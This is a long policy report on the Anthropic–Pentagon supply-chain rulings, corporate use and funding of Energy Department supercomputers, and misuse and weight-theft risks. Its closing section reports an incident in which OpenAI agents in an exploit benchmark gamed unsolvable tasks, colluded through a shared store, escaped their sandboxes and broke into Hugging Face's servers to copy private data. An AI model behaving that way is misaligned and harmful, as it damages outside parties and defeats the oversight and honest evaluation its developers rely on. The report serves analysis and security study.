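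Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. Lin found that it could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able" to enforce contractual limits through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't change a copy that is already running but could train the next model to refuse more requests.

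The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, so the remaining danger is a hidden limit that the tests miss. That could happen because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the requests a model might receive. But any developer could hide such a limit, and other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals are enough to make a supplier a risk, the government could label almost any leading developer a risk.

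Training would also be a poor way to enforce the ban on mass surveillance. A request to summarise one person's travel records looks much the same whether it comes from an analyst investigating one suspect or a program processing the records of millions, so Claude might refuse both or neither. A contract works better because it covers the whole project, provided that someone can check what the project is.

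### Why both rulings can stand

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is consistent with the two procurement laws, since section 3252 requires an adversary, which implies hostile intent, while section 4713 applies to anyone. The courts also reviewed different actions. In California, Lin considered the president's order, Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic and the designation under section 3252, while the appeals court in Washington considered only the designation under section 4713. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

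The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, and Katsas that they acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The same officials signed both designations on the same day, so it would be odd if they had a different motive for each. The courts also differed on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

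On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, but Henderson's dissent makes a rehearing more plausible.

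### OpenAI's terms

Shortly after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included two of OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. These sound very similar to the limits that Anthropic had just lost its contracts over.

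The difference may be whether the limits go beyond existing law. Altman said the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy", while Michael complained that Anthropic's terms went beyond the law. If OpenAI's contract mainly restates existing rules, the Pentagon gave up little by signing it, and the protection could shrink if the government changed its policies or read the law differently. This depends heavily on the contract's exact wording, and Altman's statement is only a summary. Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March, although he was writing about a rival on the day it replaced his company.

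A lawsuit by the news site The Intercept has since made some contract papers public. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in one version of an OpenAI contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government appeared to accept that version. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that the clause came from an early draft, that the company rejected it and that the final contract does not contain it.

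The documents don't settle who is right. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, which OpenAI's account also supports, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed.

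The request for fewer refusals has an innocent explanation. Commercial models sometimes refuse harmless questions because of alarming words, and military staff ask about explosives and enemy attacks every day. But refusals matter more on a classified network, where the developer can't watch for misuse, than in the cloud. With fewer refusals, the government's own supervisors become almost the only check on misuse.

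Developers may have more influence by cooperating than by prohibiting uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four provide for a two-way exchange of information and show that the companies are expected to help shape how the military uses their models. An engineer who helps design a military system can raise a problem before anyone has to refuse anything, but also has a stake in the project going ahead.

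### The argument over "all lawful uses"

The argument for letting the government set the limits is that it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and cut off money, and courts can stop illegal programmes, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could set its own rules, the armed forces would have to plan around several companies' moral views, which might change with a new chief executive. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the military depends on.

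The argument is stronger when decisions must be made quickly. Salem, citing the Washington Post, writes that the standoff reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Such a call would be absurd with a missile 30 minutes away. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and the company had no way to stop a deployed model.

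The best argument for the developer is that limiting a model to "lawful" uses offers little protection where the law is out of date. For example, American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers. When people had to read the records, the time this took limited what an agency could learn. Thousands of copies of a model could combine the records into a profile of almost everyone without breaking a rule that Congress wrote with human analysts in mind. The executive branch would also be the first to judge whether this was lawful, probably in secret, so a court might not see the programme for years.

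Developers also know things about their models that the customer doesn't. An aircraft maker can warn that its plane can't fly safely in certain weather without trying to command the air force. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind. Its objection to surveillance was more political, and on that issue the government has a stronger argument that Congress should decide.

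A company's refusal is an unreliable substitute for a law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and the Pentagon soon had OpenAI's models. If only one company insists on a limit, the main effect is that another company gets the contract. Companies can also drop their limits when the business is valuable enough.

Still, the government could have changed suppliers without using the supply chain label. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and nobody in either case disputed the Pentagon's right to choose one. The argument for control by elected officials justifies ending the contract, but it is a much weaker justification for a penalty that would also deter other suppliers from raising safety problems. This makes Henderson's reading of the law more attractive as policy, whatever Congress meant by "manipulate".

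### What carries over to the energy laboratories

The Pentagon's designations do not decide what the Department of Energy may buy. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule covers only Pentagon contracts, and the Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other federal work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor that runs a national laboratory could therefore use Claude for energy research even if it also works for the military, but the ban would probably cover the laboratory's work for the Pentagon.

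The appeals court's reading of section 4713 could affect the laboratories more directly. The law gives its powers to agency heads, so the energy secretary could presumably make a similar finding about a supplier whose model refuses certain tasks. The Pentagon's listing could also extend to civilian agencies after a review by several departments, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). A company that wants limits in a laboratory contract now has to consider that possibility.

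Different limits would matter at the weapons laboratories, because neither mass surveillance nor choosing targets is central to their work. Their staff are more likely to run into a limit that hardly came up in the Pentagon dispute. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. This is probably the least controversial limit for the public, but it covers the main work of Los Alamos, which is nuclear weapons. A biologist at Livermore who studies dangerous viruses to defend against them could have the same trouble as staff at the Centers for Disease Control.

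The obvious solution is a special version of the model that answers questions the ordinary version refuses and runs only on a classified machine. This would suit the laboratory's work, but it would also make theft of the weights more dangerous, because a thief could use the model at once without first having to train out its refusals.

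## Companies as partners and paying users of public machines

Companies that supply models and chips to the national laboratories also use the laboratories' computers, and some now help to pay for them. For years, a company that wanted time on a public machine could either win a free allocation and publish its findings, or pay and keep the results private. Lux, the AI machine at Oak Ridge, offers a much larger share of its time for paid use. Half of its time is for sale, and AMD, which makes its chips, will use some of that half.

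### Publish or pay

Institutions that do research at Oak Ridge for free sign an agreement with a section called "Intent to Publish", according to OLCF. A jet engine maker could apply through INCITE to study, at taxpayers' expense, how hot gas flows through a turbine, provided it meant to share the findings with other engineers. If it wanted to keep tests of its next turbine blade secret, it would pay a fee meant to cover the government's costs.

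A promise to publish works less well for AI, because a paper about training a model can leave out the weights, whereas a paper about turbine flow contains most of what the project learned. A company could probably publish a detailed article, keep its promise and still have a product that nobody else has.

### How the paid half of Lux works

AMD is "co-investing" with the Department of Energy in Lux, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. TechRadar reported that the server maker HPE contributed another $37 million in kind, and that Lux was part of a $1 billion deal that also covers Discovery, the larger machine due in 2028. Neither source gives AMD's share of the cost, so they don't show whether AMD's computing time is worth more or less than it paid.

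Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours each year and reserves half of them for paying users, public or private. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its products. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and few customers would let a chipmaker experiment on a machine this large. AMD will also pass on part of the reserved time to new partners and help them tune their software.

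A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month commitment, and a project can last up to five years. The customer can use the hours in bursts, such as 400 nodes for 18 days, or run about 40 nodes continuously for six months. If every customer bought the minimum, the paid half would have room for five customers at a time, leaving no capacity for AMD.

The price is the "DOE User Facility rate", but the facility's page for Lux doesn't give it in dollars. The minimum purchase comes to 1.4 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.8 million to $4.2 million, a modest expense for a well-funded start-up.

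The page doesn't name anyone who approves customers either. According to the page, interested partners should contact the facility, whose staff will explain how to apply. AMD presumably has a large say in practice, because it decides how much of the reserved time to offer others and will work with the partners who take it.

### What a paying customer could train

If training achieves 35 percent of the GPUs' FP8 peak, as before, the minimum purchase provides:

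175,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 GPUs × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A full year of the paid half provides ten times as much, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth of that amount. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

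| Purchase or model | Node-hours on Lux | Training compute, in FLOP | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum six-month purchase | 175,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| Two minimum purchases | 350,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | About 400,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| All paid time for a year | 1.75 million | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 |
| Grok 4 (outside estimate) | About 10 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 |

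The smallest purchase falls just short of the threshold at which European law treats a model as a possible systemic risk if training runs at 35 percent of peak performance, and just passes it at 40 percent. A customer who bought twice the minimum could therefore train a model that exceeds the threshold. The law applies to models that developers offer in the EU, so a company that sold its model only in the United States would generally have none of the law's duties.

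The threshold is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI probably passed it with GPT-4 in 2023, and the largest training runs are now hundreds of times larger. Lux is too small for a customer to rival the leading developers, but large enough to train a capable general model, or to train an existing one much further in a hazardous field such as virology.

A customer who used the minimum purchase only to run the trillion-parameter model assumed earlier could work on about 10,000 long agent tasks at once for six months.

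### Nvidia's machines at Argonne

Nvidia's partnership with Argonne would be far larger, and its terms are much less clear. Argonne is seeking at least $6 billion in private money to start building a machine that is probably Solstice. Unlike Lux, the machine appears to have no public plan for how its computing time would be divided.

If investors received half of a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, they could use their half for about 10²⁸ FLOP of training a year at FP8. That is more than 100 times what the paid half of Lux could do and almost three times the extrapolated size of the largest training run in late 2026, so a company could train a leading model at a government laboratory.

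Half of the machine's time might not satisfy the investors, however. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would earn about $1.3 billion a year if that half were always busy. Recovering $6 billion would take four and a half years, even before paying for electricity and staff, and by then the chips would be old. Investors would probably ask for more time or another benefit, such as a guaranteed government customer. The more time they got, the more Solstice would resemble a private data centre with a laboratory as its tenant.

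### The Genesis Mission's corporate pledges

Companies also support the Genesis Mission without owning part of a machine. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*), together about 70 percent of the total. In July the consortium's contributions had stood at just over $800 million, according to the American Institute of Physics.

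The administration welcomed Anthropic as one of the 11, even though its own defence department was calling the company a supply chain risk. The October pledge came six weeks after Anthropic won in California in its dispute with the Pentagon and two weeks after it lost in Washington. Anthropic had been in the first group of companies to work with the Genesis programme, but by March 2026 the programme's website no longer listed it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. The Department of Energy did not directly answer questions about Anthropic's role.

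The pledges are also good marketing. Researchers who build their software around one company's tools may have to pay for those tools or rewrite the software once the credits run out.

### Who owns the inventions, data and models

In July 2026 the Department of Energy published *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, a set of template contracts for teams that receive Genesis awards. An "other transaction" is a flexible contract exempt from many of the usual rules for grants and purchases. Each team negotiates its final terms. Customers who only buy time on Lux presumably sign a different agreement.

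Teams usually keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk. Under the templates, products based on an invention must be made substantially in the United States unless the team can show that this isn't commercially feasible. If the team breaks this rule, the department can take ownership of all the project's inventions without compensation. The department also has "march-in rights", which let it force the owner to license an invention to someone else if, for example, the owner makes no serious effort to bring the invention into use or can't meet a health or safety need.

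The contract's data terms come in an open and a proprietary version. Under the open version, the government can use and publish everything the team delivers. Under the proprietary version, the team can mark its curated data and model data as protected, which bars the government from releasing them for a set period. A related template for sharing data with the laboratories sets a five-year period. Even under the proprietary version, the team can't protect its summary report, general test results or the research data in its publications.

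The templates define an "AI artifact" broadly, to include a model's weights, prompts and outputs. Each partner owns what it develops alone, and the partners share what they develop together. If the project fine-tunes an existing model, meaning that it trains the model further, the partners can give ownership of the new weights to whoever did the training or own them jointly. In the first case, the original model's licence still applies. A laboratory that fine-tuned a company's private model on government data could therefore own the new weights but still need the company's permission to share them.

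The template for creating a model also requires the team to provide the model to scientists through the American Science Cloud, the programme's shared computing service. This gives the public a much stronger claim on the model than a promise to publish a paper would. Officials can also include the template's optional wording, which requires the model to resist attacks and have safeguards against misuse or unauthorised access. This could fill part of the gap in Oak Ridge's rules, which don't require anyone to assess a model's abilities.

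For two years after a proprietary project ends, the team needs the department's approval to give its private data or intellectual property to a foreign-controlled organisation. A permanent version of the rule covers organisations tied to China, Russia and a few other countries. But neither rule stops the team from releasing its intellectual property to the public under a free licence. During those two years, a company would need permission to sell its model to a French manufacturer but could perhaps post the weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military, if export-control law allowed it.

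The exception has a reasonable purpose, because most science spreads through open publication, which also prevents one foreign buyer from gaining an exclusive advantage. However, the exception is better suited to a model of river flow than to a model that designs viruses.

### Public money and private products

Critics could object that taxpayers are subsidising corporate products. Oak Ridge supplies the building, the staff and decades of experience with large machines. AMD gets a place to test its chips, a well-known customer and partners who learn to use its software. If paid time costs less than the market price, outside customers benefit too.

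On the other hand, the government has a new machine sooner and for less of its own money. Lux opened about a year after the department announced it, though months later than planned, according to TechRadar. Half of its time goes to public projects, and its paying users help cover the running costs. Whether this was a good bargain depends on AMD's contribution, the rate, and how much time AMD keeps. The department could settle much of the argument by publishing these three figures, without revealing anything about any customer's research.

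March-in rights protect the public less than they seem to in funded projects. They apply to inventions, which the owner can generally patent, but developers usually protect a model's weights by keeping them secret. If a company trained a valuable model with Genesis money and then neglected it, the department might have no invention to license to others. The duty to put the model on the American Science Cloud would protect the public better.

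### Suppliers' influence on research

Companies could also steer research towards problems that suit their products. The Genesis Mission required large teams to have a private partner and encouraged small teams to find one. Wilkinson reported that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and every other kind of organisation in the first 278 projects. At a conference in November, Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, asked industry to "bring us the toughest problems you got", according to MeriTalk, which helped host the event and covered it enthusiastically.

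But companies lead only 19 of those projects. Universities lead 168, the national laboratories 87 and nonprofit organisations four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The department chooses the winners, and its template contracts require teams to have a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose any conflicts that arise. Laboratories have also worked closely with their suppliers for decades to design scientific supercomputers.

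These facts are fairly good evidence that companies don't control individual projects, but companies could still influence what kinds of science get done. Free tokens and GPU time from a company make a project that uses AI cheaper than one that needs a new telescope or a longer run at a particle accelerator. A physicist who would have proposed an experiment may propose a model instead, without any company asking for it. The pledges probably matter more through this effect than through any formal say over the projects.

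### Displaced science and the dispute over diverted funds

The most contentious issue is how much funding other science would lose. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy asked Congress for $7.14 billion for its Office of Science for fiscal 2027, a cut of $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, while seeking more for supercomputers. The department says funding for high-energy physics research would fall from $861 million to $710 million, and nuclear physics would lose $120 million for operations and maintenance.

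The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the office's budget, warned of layoffs at the laboratories and the cancellation of university projects. It asked Congress to reject an $890 million cut to research and add $420 million instead. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a wider research portfolio and not replace other agencies' work.

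Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, on the same day the government announced $5 billion for Genesis (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has called for Congress to put more money into research (Axios, 2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*).

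A more serious charge is that officials have already moved money that Congress meant for other research. When the department created a separate AI and quantum office in November 2025, scientists feared that the new office would take parts of the Office of Science, Cho reported for *Science*. Gil has disputed later reports that money was diverted, according to Zhang.

Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software, supports the charge with figures, but they are weak. It claims that nuclear physics grants fell by 18 percent and that another 10 percent of the rest went to Genesis. It concludes that one in three researchers whose grants expire will lose their funding, but the two reductions together come to only about 26 percent. The post attributes the second reduction to a requirement that agencies redirect part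 of their budgets, but the executive order that created Genesis sets no such percentage.

A separate dispute concerns the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. At a hearing in July, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Kratsios about reports that officials had taken nearly $1 billion from the foundation for a project his office backed, and whether that money was part of the Genesis commitments. Kratsios denied that the White House was interfering but said he wasn't familiar with the details of the foundation's funds, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*.

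Gil and his critics may partly mean different things by "diverting". If the nuclear physics programme gives a grant to an AI project about nuclear physics, the money stays in the account that Congress chose. An official could truthfully say that the money was not diverted, even if a physicist whose ordinary grant ended had lost that funding to Genesis. Some of the money for Genesis was also new. The template contracts cite a 2025 law in which Congress gave the department $150 million for AI models and the science cloud.

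Gil said in July that over $250 million for the first Genesis awards came from the department's budget, according to AIP. Even if all of it came from the Office of Science, it would be about 3 percent of that office's $8.2 billion budget. That is enough to end many small grants, but far less than the $1.1 billion cut that the White House proposed. The proposed cut is therefore a larger threat to other science, though Congress had not agreed to it by late November. A table showing which accounts paid for each award would help settle the dispute more than further denials would.

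### Projects that outsiders cannot examine

Paid projects on Lux can be confidential, so the public may never learn what half of the machine is used for. A customer could train a model above the EU threshold there without publicly disclosing its purpose, test results or even existence. Oak Ridge also plans a security upgrade that would allow unclassified weapons data, which would probably add projects that are even harder to discuss in public.

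Companies would reply that they are paying for secrecy. No drug maker would test its best molecules on a public machine if it had to share the results, and a customer with something to hide could rent chips from a commercial cloud. Oak Ridge also checks who its users are, bans work on weapons of mass destruction and can monitor everything users do. In that sense, a confidential project on Lux gets more government scrutiny than the same project at a private data centre.

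The reply is a good argument for protecting commercial secrets but a weaker one for disclosing nothing, because the machine is public and the government's name makes its users look trustworthy. Oak Ridge could publish each customer's name, the general purpose of the project and the node-hours used. It must already count the hours to bill the customer, and the count shows the most training the customer could have done, so nobody would need to read the customer's files to work that out. Oak Ridge could then ask any customer that had used more than about 200,000 node-hours whether it had trained a general-purpose model and how it had tested the model. The department already expects funded teams with proprietary data to provide a summary and general test results that they can't keep secret, so it could ask much the same of paying customers.

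## Misuse by authorised users, intruders and AI agents

A public computing centre knows who its users are and how many node-hours they use, but much less about what they do with a model. An authorised user could use a model for a forbidden purpose, and an intruder or a dishonest employee could steal computing time or model weights. An AI agent could also exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI exceeded their instructions and broke into another company's systems, though they worked from OpenAI's research computers, not a national supercomputer.

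### A forbidden purpose behind a valid account

To misuse a model on a machine like Frontier, an approved user needs the model's weights, computing time and a project that looks legitimate. Open-weight models are easy to get, and Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of them trail the best closed models by only about four months. The developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, so any supervision has to come from the computing centre.

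The short lag also limits how long developers can keep a dangerous ability from the public. Since April 2026 they have offered some of their most powerful models only to vetted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI restricted a cyber model and one for the life sciences. If the lag is also four months in these fields, anyone could have downloaded a comparable open-weight model by about August. But the four-month figure is an average, and open-weight models may be further behind in such specialised skills.

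Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that small models can't yet find security flaws on their own. This makes public machines more important, because the large open-weight models that might find them don't fit on a laptop but could fit on one node of Lux.

The evidence that leading models could help with cyberattacks is fairly strong. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. These figures come from an Anthropic programme in which partners looked for flaws to fix. But attackers look for the same flaws, and Mythos also wrote working programs to exploit them.

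The evidence is weaker in biology. In a randomised trial published in 2026, novices tried laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models had no statistically significant effect on the trial's main measure, so chance alone could explain the difference between the groups. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Los Alamos and OpenAI, in which AI improved novices' skills.

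Both findings could be right. If a procedure has five steps and AI raises a novice's chance of success at each from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of completing all five rises only from about 3 to 8 percent. A trial would need many participants to detect that difference. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025.

A supercomputer would add more to hacking than to biology. A computer can check at once whether an attempt to break into a program has worked, so an attacker can make many attempts. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but Lux could work on about 130,000 long tasks at once. In biology, someone still has to grow the cells and run the experiment, and using more copies of a model doesn't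 make the cells grow faster.

Oak Ridge's controls would probably detect an attack launched from one of its machines on an outside system, because the traffic would be unusual. They are much less likely to detect a user who asks a model for a harmful plan or program and downloads the answer as a small text file. A job that runs a language model looks much the same in the accounting records whatever the user asks, and staff aren't required to read users' files.

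Still, a careful criminal would probably rent chips instead. Renting eight GPUs for a year would cost about $140,000 to $210,000, at $2 to $3 an hour each, and the cloud company would probably ask fewer questions. The main attraction of a public machine is that the time is free, so the main concern is probably a real scientist who already has an allocation and starts using it for something else.

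### Stolen computing time

The best-known theft of time on a nuclear weapons computer involved insiders. In February 2018 Russia arrested engineers at the Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, where Soviet scientists developed their first atomic bomb, for using its supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency (earning digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations). The supercomputer was supposed to be offline (Morris, 2018), and the engineers were caught after connecting it to the internet, according to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018).

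The group may have gone undetected for some time. They mined from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers, according to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The court convicted three employees and sentenced one to three years and three months in prison.

The case shows that a network's isolation depends on the people who look after it, but not that anyone stole secrets. Private use of AI may be harder to detect than mining. Miners need an internet connection to collect their coins, but an employee could run a language model on an isolated machine without one.

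The theft was also small. The court put the damage at $17,700, which at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour would pay for one Lux node, enough for hundreds of agent tasks at once, for between one and one and a half months. (The court may have counted only electricity, in which case the engineers used more computing time than this.)

In May 2020, outsiders used login details stolen from academics to break into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020). TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that the Jülich research centre in Germany shut down three systems and the Technical University in Dresden shut down one. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, offline and had to replace every password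 and login key, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) is a first-hand account by the person who led the response at the University of Bath, whose machine had about 400 users. Researchers often have accounts at several centres and log in with a key, a file that replaces the password. A key can have its own password, but the centre can't tell whether it does, so intruders who take over one account may be able to log in at another centre without guessing a password.

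Warnings spread more slowly than the intrusions. Jülich's warning reached ARCHER through the manufacturer Cray's German office and then its British one. Bath's email system marked the response team's messages as spam. The university took its machine offline on 13 May and reopened it nine days later without knowing how the intruders had gained full control. Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people outside the classified world still didn't know how.

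The intruders' motive is uncertain. INCIBE says they mined the cryptocurrency Monero, but EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centres, mentioned mining software only "in some instances". Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage. He has no proof, but the intruders fully controlled some machines and could also have copied research data.

The break-ins are good evidence that one stolen login can endanger several centres, and that a centre may never find out what an intruder did. They provide little evidence about the theft of AI models, because hardly anyone kept models on such machines in 2020. Oak Ridge requires a one-time code at login, so a stolen key file would not be enough to get in there. But the code would not stop someone already inside from using an unknown flaw to gain wider access.

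A more recent case, if genuine, would be far more serious. Yee reported in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* that a hacker claims to have taken more than 10 petabytes of data, including missile schematics, from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, which has more than 6,000 clients. The hacker has posted samples, but the breach remains unverified, according to TechRadar's *‘FlamingChina’ hacker claims to have stolen over 10 petabytes*.

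Copying 10 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about three months, so a centre that monitored its outgoing traffic should notice. Copying the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take 13 minutes. Scientists often move files of that size, so to spot the theft a centre would have to know which files were weights and who was allowed to copy them.

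### Security for weights

RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

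By this measure, the Sarov engineers were a level 3 threat. Even that level would be hard to defend against on an open-science machine, which has many users from many countries who run their own software and copy large files home. This weakness matters a lot for a company's private weights, or for a model that a team has trained to be unusually good at something dangerous, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Los Alamos keeps OpenAI's weights on an isolated network, which prevents most remote attacks but not attacks by insiders.

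*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power and health care. It describes four ways to get AI developers to protect their models. Congress could set mandatory standards, which would provide the most security but cost the industry the most. The government could buy only from developers that meet its standards. Companies could certify one another. They could also cooperate with the government voluntarily, which would cost them the least but achieve the least.

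Purchase conditions seem the most natural choice for the national laboratories, because the Department of Energy already negotiates with the developers. But these conditions protect weights only while the developer has them. A laboratory that accepts a copy of the weights needs to protect it just as well, or a thief will target the laboratory instead.

The Genesis Mission makes this harder by connecting systems that used to be separate, and Lee argues in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* that it is connecting them faster than it secures them. Laboratories traditionally relied on a strong outer barrier and a small number of vetted users. Under Genesis, a single job might use a laboratory's supercomputer, a commercial cloud and data shared with outside partners, so a stolen login could give an attacker access to all three. The programme also depends on publicly available AI software,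 which an attacker could tamper with before a laboratory installs it. Lee thinks the laboratories lack the staff and the records of normal behaviour needed to recognise a suspicious user.

Lee has a commercial interest in this argument because he is a director at ShorePoint, a cybersecurity contractor, and recommends that agencies pay for security assessments and better monitoring. He cites no break-in, test result or audit at any laboratory, so his claim that security is behind schedule is an informed opinion. His point that more connections give intruders more ways in is hard to dispute, and the events of 2020 support it.

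*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary by a research intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concludes that as laboratories become harder to attack, thieves are likely to try their less careful partners. It recommends strict identity checks for the American Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also warns that the government could mistake an attempt to steal a company's model from a shared system for spying on nuclear weapons, and respond more harshly than the theft deserved.

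### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The incident in July 2026 began during a routine test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but all the agents could fetch software from the same internal store.

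According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass. They noticed traces of other agents in the software store and began to leave messages there. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed.

About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

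About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used unreported flaws and login details that people had accidentally left on the internet. Less than 13 hours after running their first program on one of the company's servers, they controlled several groups of servers. They also copied private code and data.

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to the tasks. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained them honestly, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, there was no such check. METR's account better explains why the agents kept going once they had the answers.

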